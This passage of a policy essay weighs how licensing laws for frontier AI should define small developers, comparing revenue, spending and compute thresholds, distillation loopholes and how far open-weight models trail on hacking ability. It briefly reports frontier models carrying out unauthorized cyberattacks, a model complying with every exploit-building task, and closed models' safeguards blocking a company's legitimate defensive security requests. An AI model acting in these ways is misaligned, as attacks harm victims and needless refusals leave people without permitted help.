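Every size test is slow to register growth during the year, and the delay depends on the period the test measures. If a company with no previous sales launches a frontier model in January and earns $90 million a month, its revenue passes $500 million in June. Under SB 53 it becomes a large developer only the following January, when the full set of duties applies with no grace period. The delay gives the company six months to prepare, but the state treats it as small during that time, even though its sales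 have passed $500 million.

If the FRONTIER Act were fully in force and the same company had already spent $1 billion on AI, it would qualify as large on February 1. Its framework would be due 90 days later, in early May, a month before the company reached California's threshold. After a bad year, the company could drop out of California's upper category the next January, but under the federal bill's longer period, its good year would still count for up to three years.

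Monthly checks give the regulator more current information, but developers lose the certainty of an annual test. A 90-day grace period restores some of that certainty. It would be too short, however, if a licensing law required a company that outgrew its exemption to file a full application and stop selling during a six-month wait for a decision.

### The case for regulating companies instead of models

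In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a company's size should usually determine whether the law covers it, with no separate compute test. Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. The duties could range from disclosure to the kind of operating license a nuclear plant needs.

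They first argue that a model's features are poor and worsening signs of danger. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics although OpenAI almost certainly trained it with far less than 10^26 operations. Lawmakers who rely on compute must also settle technical questions, such as whether a failed training run counts. But spending is also a proxy, and it is one step further from the model. A company can spend $1 billion on AI without building anything dangerous. Their clause also requires somebody to decide which research aims at abilities comparable to "typical human cognition," which is at least as hard as counting operations.

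Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves. It might fail to protect an algorithm that a foreign government wants to steal, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models that are fairly safe separately might be dangerous when the company uses them together. This is the paper's most convincing argument, but it bears more on what a law should require than on whom it should cover. SB 53 begins with a compute test and still makes large developers describe their internal governance, their security and their own use of their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that combining a compute test with company-level requirements would bring many of the same benefits.

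The case for a company test also assumes that the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models, so legislators would have to revise the test less often. That seems right for Google or OpenAI but is less clear for newcomers, the companies a simplified route is meant to help. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised billions of dollars less than a year after its founding. Legislators would also have to lower the spending threshold as training gets cheaper, even if the same companies stay at the frontier.

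The paper cites banking and insurance, where products change quickly and American law often regulates the firm rather than each product. It contrasts them with medicines, which regulators approve one at a time because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. The comparison supports continuous supervision of AI companies, whose models can face new attacks at any time. It gives less support for exempting small developers. A small American bank needs a charter just as a large one does, though regulators supervise it less intensively afterward.

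Ball and Ramakrishnan also say that a high spending line would spare startups and let a government with few AI experts concentrate on a handful of companies. They concede that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far below the line. They argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules if that happened, but say of the other developers that "we do not have any very good answer." This is a serious gap for a licensing regime, because those other developers are the ones that need a simplified route or an exemption.

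The last premise is that companies could not easily evade the test by dividing their spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already know how to trace subsidiaries to their parent company, and with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would be obvious. This deals with sham subsidiaries well enough, but genuine partnerships are harder to address. One company might design a model while a second, which owns a minority of its shares, supplies the computers and sells the product. If neither controls the other, an affiliate rule does not add their spending together, and both could stay under a threshold that they would exceed as a single company.

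The paper allows for a mixed test that would cover a company only if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and also spent a certain amount each year. The FRONTIER Act's two upper tiers work this way, with a revenue threshold added. This helps startups, which can avoid the heavier duties by staying below either the compute threshold or the size threshold. But a company that spends $5 billion a year could also avoid them by keeping every model just below 10^26 operations.

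## Defining a small developer by training compute

California, New York and Illinois consider a company's revenue only after it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A licensing law could drop the revenue test and use compute alone to determine who gets a simplified route. Any developer whose models were all trained with fewer than a set number of operations would count as small. That would work if a company's size always matched the size of its models. The two were fairly well correlated when governments first chose their thresholds in 2023, but the correlation has been weakening.

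### What a training run costs

A developer can estimate a run's compute from two numbers that it chooses in advance: N, the number of parameters in the model, and D, the number of tokens in the training data. (A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.) The standard estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterward takes about four more.

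Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is above the lowest threshold in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and about a sixteenth of the compute at which California's law would apply.

Training compute can also be converted to a dollar cost. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 4.4 million chip-hours and costs about $9 million, while a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million.

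The assumed speed is realistic, if slightly low. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give Nvidia's H100 chip a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and assume that developers achieve half of that, or about 4.9 × 10^14. Newer chips are faster, but their higher rents offset part of the saving. The assumed price is less reliable because rents depend on contract length and chip scarcity, so the table also gives the costs at $3 an hour.

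| Training compute | Where the figure matters | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU duties for general-purpose models | $139,000 | $208,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Lowest threshold of the 2024 permit bill | $1.4 million | $2.1 million |
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | The 70-billion-parameter model | $9 million | $13 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | Heavier EU duties | $14 million | $21 million |
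| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York and Illinois | $139 million | $208 million |

These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. They are close to the figure legislators used. According to CSIS, both California's vetoed SB 1047 and an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act paired 10^26 operations with a compute cost of $100 million.

The Commission recommends the formula only for certain dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* explains that many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each input through only part of the network. If such a model has a trillion parameters but uses 30 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer who counted all the parameters would get 9 × 10^25 and wrongly expect the heavier European duties.

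### The two European thresholds

The EU uses two compute thresholds. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer has the documentation and copyright duties described earlier. The Commission had not changed that figure by July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Since August 2, it has been able to fine developers that ignore these duties.

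Many startups can afford a training run of 10^23 FLOP, so this threshold does little to separate small developers from large ones. A developer above it can still be out of scope because of what its model does. For example, the Commission does not consider a model general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. By the same logic, the ten-person company whose model spots fraudulent insurance claims would have no duties under this part of the Act, despite using 2 × 10^24 FLOP. It probably would have duties if it used the same compute to train an office assistant.

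The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities," meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and applies heavier safety duties to it. CSIS, using estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, counted around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and three above 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers seldom publish the training compute of their newest models.

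A developer can usually tell in advance whether it will exceed the compute threshold. The European Commission expects it to estimate the compute before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. The estimate may be off by as much as 30%, so a developer that expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP could still exceed the threshold.

The count includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. It excludes failed experiments and safety tests. Testing a model more thoroughly therefore does not move a small developer closer to the threshold, although it would under the spending test in the FRONTIER Act.

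The count continues after release, because the Commission regards later training by the same developer as part of the same model's life. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model later spent about $5 million training it on another 9 trillion tokens, that training would add about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take the total past 10^25 and trigger the heavier duties.

A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It must supply evidence, such as test results, and meet the heavier duties while the Commission decides. Its case cannot rely on safeguards it has built around the model. A small developer with an inefficient model can use this route to leave the heavier tier, but doing so is expensive.

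### Where compute and company size part ways

As chips get cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers companies with less money. If the price of an operation fell by 30% a year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $48 million after three years instead of $139 million. Companies that could not afford such a run when legislators set the threshold could then afford one and would need a license for it.

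Better algorithms let a developer get the same result with fewer operations. If efficiency triples every year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is less than the 70-billion-parameter model uses. That training run would cost about $5 million at today's assumed prices, and under $2 million if chips also got cheaper at the rate above. A developer could then match today's frontier models without coming near California's threshold.

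Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Across that range, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take between 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in three years. The lower figure is below every threshold in the table except the first, and the higher one is above the EU's 10^25.

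Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. If they are right, a startup that trains modest models benefits less than these averages suggest. Individual methods can still cut compute substantially. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. By the formula, a model of equal size would then need less than a sixth of the compute.

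Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, saves even more. Suppose a large model that uses 200 billion parameters per token generates a trillion tokens of training data. Generating text skips the adjustment step and takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on that text takes another 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. For about $720,000 in compute, a small company may get much of the ability of a model that cost more than $100 million to train. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the text, if the text is private, but not the compute used to train the stronger model.

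A company can also fine-tune an open-weight model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, but a firm that downloads one still benefits from all the original training. The firm's own compute is therefore a poor measure of what the finished product can do.

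Developers can use more compute when a model runs and less when it trains, for example by letting it reason at length or generate many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at runtime, though these figures are illustrative rather than measured. This approach suits a startup, which could spend $1.4 million on training and charge customers for the runtime compute as they use the product.

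None of the threshold regimes that Ansari surveyed, including the EU's, counts this later compute. Counting it would close the gap, but a developer could not predict the total before launch because it depends on how much customers use the model.

Some developers do not pay for their compute. Cloud companies give credits to startups, and universities may get time on public supercomputers. A threshold in FLOP counts donated compute like any other, so five researchers with a $14 million grant of computer time could reach the EU's upper threshold even if they had no money for lawyers. Whether a cost threshold includes donated compute depends on how the law values it. An early version of SB 1047 used the average market price of cloud computing, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so donated compute would have counted in full. The FRONTIER Act counts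 what a company pays, which may leave donated compute out.

### Five people and a borrowed model

Suppose five people download an open-weight model that another company trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations. They spend $50,000 on chips to adapt it for architects. At the assumed prices, this buys 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/2,800 of the compute used in the original training run. Whether they need a license may depend on whether the law adds the other company's compute to theirs.

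California's SB 53 counts the original training compute when classifying a model, but apparently not when classifying its developer. A model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so the adapted model seems to be a frontier model. A frontier developer, however, is someone who trained such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power for it to meet the threshold. The five people who adapted the model used almost none, so on the most natural reading they do not inherit the original compute and have no duties under the law.

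The definition of a developer refers to the provision that contains the counting rule, so a regulator could argue that the inherited compute counts toward the five people's total. That reading is strained, because they never used that compute. But under a licensing law, their whole business could be illegal if they wrongly assumed it didn't count, so a legislature should settle the question in the text.

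Under the natural reading, much richer companies could also avoid being classed as frontier developers. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another continues training it with 6 × 10^25 more, the result is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer. Each would have spent about $83 million on compute.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or $46 million, far more than the five people would use. According to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, Austria's regulator estimates that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold for modifying it would be about $18 million.

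Small firms often cannot find out how much compute was used to train the original model. If they cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the EU's upper tier and a third of 10^23 FLOP (3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. The lower limit is equivalent to about $46,000 of compute. The five people's $50,000 job would therefore exceed it if they had chosen a much smaller model whose developer never disclosed its compute.

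The consequences would be mild for a firm that passed the limit while modifying a model below the upper tier. It would have to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the new data, and document its own changes and training data, but not the whole model. If the model were in the upper tier, the firm would also take on the heavier safety duties.

The European Commission defends a relative limit by arguing that training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. Its *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning stays outside the rule. This is persuasive for firms adapting very large models, and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach the one-third limit. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

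New York initially tried to address distillation directly. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The smaller, distilled model also had to have capabilities similar or equivalent to those of the original.

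The law applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, so a startup that distilled a single model for $6 million was exempt despite that clause. It would have needed to distill 17 such models to be covered.

Developers would still have had trouble predicting whether the clause applied to them. A developer cannot know before training whether its model will match the stronger one, and chatbot text is so common online that the developer may not know whose outputs are in its data. According to CSIS, New York's legislators removed the reference to distillation from the final text. CSIS also points out that a clause about distillation misses any other technique that produces small but powerful models.

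The European rules treat merging and distillation inconsistently. A developer that merges existing models' weights into a new model has to include the compute used to produce those weights in its total, while a developer that distills the same models does not. Two developers could therefore get similar abilities from the same models but fall on different sides of the threshold.

### The argument over thresholds since 2024

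Heim and Koessler (2024) made the main case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argued that compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities, and that regulators can measure it early and verify it externally. They proposed thresholds as an initial filter to select models for closer examination. Regulators would update the thresholds over time and use them with other measures.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, replied the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. She called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

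The two positions are closer than they sound, because Heim and Koessler did not want compute to determine what a developer must do. But in a simplified licensing route, it would determine many of those obligations. If a filter wrongly selects a harmless model, the next stage is supposed to correct the mistake, but for a small developer that stage is a license application, with its cost and delay. And if developers below the threshold are exempt, there is no next stage to catch a dangerous model that the filter missed.

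Later work has mostly kept compute as a starting point, but with less confidence in it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues that governments should be able to pause AI development, supports using compute because it is objective and allows early intervention, but acknowledges that progress in algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete. Ansari likewise considers thresholds useful for initial screening but insufficient for regulating what happens after training.

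*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that imperfect measures such as compute, revenue and spending are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. It also cites the compute used in the first stage of training as a good example of how such a measure can go wrong. Both points are right, and they leave small developers with a tradeoff. A more accurate test is less likely to misclassify a harmless startup, but the startup may have to finish training before it learns which category it is in.

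The lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn agree that companies need clear lines but doubt that FLOP is the right unit. They warn that some developers might stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation and release worse models as a result. This seems unlikely at 10^26 FLOP, where an application costs little compared with training. At 10^24, where it could cost more than training, a developer would have a strong reason to stop early.

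### Updating the number

A legislature can let officials change the threshold without a new law. In the EU, the Commission can already adjust the 10^25 figure and add other indicators. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says such mechanisms go some way toward making the AI Act future-proof. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing MLex, reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026.

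Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's aim. If the law targets a fixed level of dangerous ability, officials should lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and it will cover more small developers each year. If the law targets the most advanced models of the day, officials should raise the threshold as the leading companies use more compute, and small developers will no longer be covered. The EU's definition supports raising it, because the European Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" do not refer to a fixed level. A licensing law that failed to choose between these aims would leave small developers unsure whether the threshold will rise or fall, as well as when it will change.

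Updates to the threshold also make it harder for developers to know in advance whether they will qualify for the simplified route. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model starts training when the threshold is 10^25. If officials lower it to 5 × 10^24 halfway through, the developer needs a license for a model on which it has already spent several million dollars. A law can avoid this by applying the threshold that was in force when the run began. The drawback is that the new threshold doesn't cover runs already under way, which seems acceptable if officials expect the danger to grow gradually, but less so after a serious incident.

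### Adding a test of cost or revenue

A cost test can protect small developers from falling chip prices. If a law covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, a developer that exceeds the compute threshold but spends only $48 million stays exempt. At the assumed chip speed, once chip prices drop below about $1.44 an hour, 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, and the cost threshold determines who is covered.

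The developer can predict the result fairly well if the law specifies which price to use. The early version of SB 1047 used the average market price at the start of training, as reasonably assessed by the developer, so later price changes could not alter the result. The word "reasonably" leaves some room for dispute, which an official quarterly price would remove.

A test based on last year's revenue is even clearer. But if a developer must also exceed the compute threshold to lose the exemption, neither test addresses distillation or fine-tuning, because a model trained with little compute stays exempt however capable it is.

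Michigan's H.B. 4668, which has not passed, uses spending thresholds instead of compute thresholds. As CSIS summarizes it, the bill covers a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer spent more than $100 million on computing for models in the previous 12 months. A large company could not avoid the law by making a cheap model, and a startup would know from its own budget that it was exempt. The bill would still not cover a startup whose cheap model proved dangerous.

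### Adding a test of capabilities

Only a test of the model itself can identify a startup whose model is highly capable but took relatively little compute to train. The European Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk tier because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a protein model developed by the startup EvolutionaryScale. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold.

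This power removes much of the certainty that a threshold gives a small developer, which can calculate its compute before training but can't predict what officials will conclude afterward. Under the AI Act, the heavier duties begin when the Commission informs the developer of its decision, and the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. It can keep selling the model in the meantime if it meets those duties.

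*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects capability tests as the main threshold because they cannot account for every risk an advanced system might pose. That is a good reason to keep a compute threshold alongside the tests, but not a strong reason to drop the tests, since compute does not measure any of those risks directly.

Lower thresholds for particular kinds of data offer some of the same protection and give developers more warning, because a developer knows before training what data it will use and therefore which threshold applies. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI bans certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 if the data consists mainly of biological sequences, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. The Biden administration's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked, set the biological threshold at 10^23.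 Such thresholds only work for dangers that legislators can link to a type of data. A model that is unusually good at hacking, for example, learns mainly from ordinary text and code, so its training data would not identify it.

A licensing law that relied on tests after training would also need rules for products already on sale. If the authority decided that a startup's only model needed a full license, it could grant a provisional one so that the startup could keep serving its existing customers during the review, unless the test had found a danger serious enough to stop sales at once.

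## Whether small developers pose less risk

Every size test assumes that the authority can safely check small developers less. A standard economic argument for exempting small firms from regulation is that they do less of whatever causes the harm, even if they are no more careful than large firms. This is true of some AI products and doubtful for others.

### The economic case for an exemption

Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, compares what a regulation costs with the harm it prevents. Regulating a firm costs a fixed amount, FC, however small the firm is, plus an amount a for each unit of its activity. For each unit, the regulation prevents harm worth b. The government should exempt the firm if the costs exceed the benefit:

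FC + a × Size > b × Size

which is the same as

Size < FC / (b − a)

The second line holds only if b is larger than a. Otherwise the regulation is not worth its cost for any firm, large or small.

Suppose a license for AI hiring tools costs each company $3 million a year, plus $1 for every job applicant the tool screens, and prevents $4 worth of unfair treatment per applicant. The net benefit is $3 per applicant, so the license is worth its fixed cost only for companies that screen more than one million applicants a year. A company that screens 200,000 would spend $3.2 million to prevent $800,000 of harm, so society gains $2.4 million by exempting it. A company that screens five million would spend $8 million to prevent $20 million of harm, so it should need the license.

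An exemption also has costs, because the authority has to enforce it and firms have to work out whether they qualify. If these costs came to $600,000 per exempt company, the cutoff would fall to 800,000 applicants. Bradford adds that the government should not exempt a firm merely because regulation would put it out of business. If regulating the firm prevents more harm than it costs, including the value of the lost products, the firm should close.

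Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, showed that when compliance is relatively cheaper for large firms, lighter rules for small ones can sometimes make some people better off and nobody worse off. Douglas and Land Pejoska, in the Australian Treasury article *Regulation and small business*, also find that lighter rules for small firms can increase the net benefit of regulation, but warn that they can discourage those firms from growing.

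The right cutoff is harder to find when firms change their size in response to it, as Kaplow (2017) shows in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*. A higher cutoff gives a firm just above it a reason to shrink and become exempt. The firm saves its compliance costs but gives up some profit. For a firm that is undecided about shrinking, these amounts are equal, so only the change in harm matters when setting the cutoff.

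For example, a regulated firm might make 100 units that each do $2 of harm, then cut its output to 60 units and become exempt. If each unit then does $5 of harm, total harm rises from $200 to $300, but if each does $3, it falls to $180. Expensive compliance therefore does not always justify a larger exemption. In Kaplow's model, the best policy can be no exemption, however much compliance costs.

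### When one user is enough

Bradford's formula assumes that the benefit of regulation grows with the amount of regulated activity and is zero when there is none. For example, a minimum wage law has no benefit at a company without employees.

A biased hiring tool fits the premise that small developers pose less risk well. It harms applicants one at a time, so a company that screens 200,000 applicants does roughly a twenty-fifth as much harm as one that screens five million.

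The premise may fail for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because one user could be enough. Suppose a license still costs $3 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion attack by one percentage point. It then prevents $10 million of expected harm, whether the developer has ten customers or ten million. If this fixed benefit is B, the condition for an exemption becomes

FC + a × Size > B + b × Size

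When B is larger than FC and b is larger than a, no developer is small enough to exempt.

Bradford considers a related objection from the law professor Richard Pierce, who argues that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation targets. Bradford replies that exempting firms below some size is still worthwhile, because the benefit of regulating a firm shrinks to nothing as the firm does. That reply doesn't work for AI developers, because the harm doesn't shrink with the firm.

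Attackers choose their tools, and they have reason to choose a developer that asks few questions. A defender of exemptions could say that a developer with ten customers is unlikely to have a terrorist among them, but this assumes that attackers are spread evenly among all users. A tiny developer can also have millions of users it knows nothing about if it releases an open-weight model.

Bradford says the best measure of size is usually whatever increases the benefit of regulation, such as the amount of pollution a factory discharges. For a hiring tool, this is the number of applicants. For a model that could be used for hacking, it is mainly how well the model can hack, and revenue is useful only if it tracks that ability.

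### How far open-weight models trail

Most small developers' models are surely weaker than frontier models, but a licensing law has to account for the strongest models that small developers have. The best evidence of how capable those could be comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. A small firm can have a model at least as capable as the best of these, even if it has never trained one.

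Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists a May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson. The gap was eight points on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability separately. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take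 a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such simulations.

Later estimates are similar or lower. Mozilla, which advocates open models, put the gap at about 4.4 months in September, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). The engineer Sebastian Raschka found lags of roughly two to six months, and only 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (Head Topics).

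Other evidence suggests a wider gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. Results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) point the same way:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
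| Fixing real software faults (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Turning known flaws into attacks (public) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 scores like a frontier model on the science questions but not on the private programming test, which developers cannot have trained on. It also does poorly on ExploitBench, the attack test, even though that test is public, so its scores depend on the type of skill tested as well as on whether developers could have seen the questions.

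Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows that measuring a model's lag with a single figure in months can be misleading. By Raschka's count, it was 95 days behind in general ability, but it did far worse in a joint British and American test of its hacking skills, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

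Small developers' models are probably less dangerous than frontier models from the same month, sometimes by a wide margin. But an exemption has no end date, so it would still apply once their models caught up with today's frontier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. If a lag of four to seven months held, open-weight models would match them between August and November, though AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict this. Even so, a legislature that exempts developers because they trail the frontier should expect that reason to no longer hold within a year.

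Hardware requirements add some protection. Mozilla's setup for running Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips, more than most people who download the model have. But an attacker can rent the chips, or pay a company that already hosts the model. AISI estimated that one attempt at the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

### The developers behind these models

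Z.ai, which made the strongest open-weight model of June 2026, would have qualified for a small developer's route under a revenue test. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million at which California treats a frontier developer as large. But investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI, more than 600 times its revenue. Jayapal's charter framework uses valuation instead, and would have required Z.ai to get the approval of Congress.

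A compute test could miss it too. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai trained an earlier model, GLM-4.7, with 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a twentieth of California's threshold. Its estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 are also below 10^25. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of it on Epoch's index, with less than a tenth of the training compute. At the chip prices assumed earlier, that compute would cost about $8 million for Kimi K2.5 and $92 million for GPT-5, though Epoch calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

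Distillation may explain part of this. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that the security firm Graphistry has suggested GLM-5.2 copied GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

None of these developers is a small startup. China backs Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba through an $8 billion state fund and other means, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Google and OpenAI have also released open-weight models. The lag is therefore little evidence of what ten people could train from scratch. It is more relevant to well-funded challengers with low sales, which are the companies that a revenue or compute test is most likely to misclassify.

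### Weaker safeguards and risk that moves

A small developer may be less careful than a large one, or less able to pay for precautions. A company of ten people cannot staff a security team around the clock, so its unreleased models may be easier to steal. Kaplow notes that small firms are also less deterred by fines and lawsuits, because they cannot pay large damages and have less of a reputation to lose. A startup with $2 million in the bank has little more to fear from a $1 billion judgment than from a $2 million one. This is a standard argument for checking firms in advance, and Kaplow finds it ironic that governments often exempt the firms it applies to most.

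There is little direct evidence on AI developers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 close to the frontier in ability but far behind on safety. CAISI's results are more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did, but it resisted every publicly known attempt to hijack it through planted instructions. Z.ai published no results of its own for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

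This counts against Z.ai, but it is weak evidence that small developers pose more risk. Z.ai also differs from OpenAI and Anthropic in where it is based and in releasing its weights, and a company worth $65 billion could afford to test its safeguards. Large size doesn't guarantee safety either, since the models that carried out unauthorized cyberattacks in 2026 were frontier models, and most frontier models come from large companies. The argument from deterrence is a better reason to doubt small firms' safety practices than these comparisons are.

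An exemption can also change who does the risky work. Kaplow cites research by Becker and Henderson suggesting that American factory production moved to small new plants, which officials rarely inspected, and that this contributed to worse air quality. In AI, a large company that would need a license to train a model could pay an exempt partner to train it instead. People whose requests a licensed developer has refused could take them to an exempt one.

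Affiliate rules would not catch a partnership between two independent companies. An exemption based on the model's abilities would work better, because a dangerous model would not qualify, no matter who trained it.

### What smaller and open developers contribute

Regulators have to weigh these risks against what the public would lose if licensing drove small developers out. AISI warns about open-weight models but also relies on them, because some safety research, including work by its own transparency team, requires access to a model's weights. Academic researchers can examine an open-weight model's internals or retrain it without a company's permission, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the copy their results depend on.

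Open models can help defenders too. After an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the company asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT. It used Z.ai's GLM instead. Competition has also made AI cheaper. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models always solved.

Bradford counts the loss of these benefits against regulation, and it can outweigh a modest reduction in risk. Kaplow's model omits competition, so his case for small exemptions would be weaker in a market with only a few large suppliers. But researchers can study most questions about how models work using a model that is bad at hacking. The benefits are therefore a strong argument against licensing weak models, but a much weaker one for releasing dangerous models without a check. The developer also doesn't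 need to be small to provide them, since OpenAI's open weights are as useful to a university as a startup's are.

### One standard with less paperwork

A legislature can ease the burden on small developers by simplifying the procedure or by lowering the standard. The economists' tiers often lower the standard. In one of Bradford's examples, most factories must cut a pollutant to two parts per million, but small ones only have to cut it to five. Under a simpler procedure, every factory would have to reach two parts per million, but small ones might report yearly instead of monthly.

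Lowering the licensing standard for small developers makes sense when a small firm does proportionately little harm, but not when a single model could cause a catastrophe, because an attack using that model would be just as harmful if its developer was small. Simplifying the procedure is easier to justify than lowering the standard, as long as the authority still gets the information it needs.

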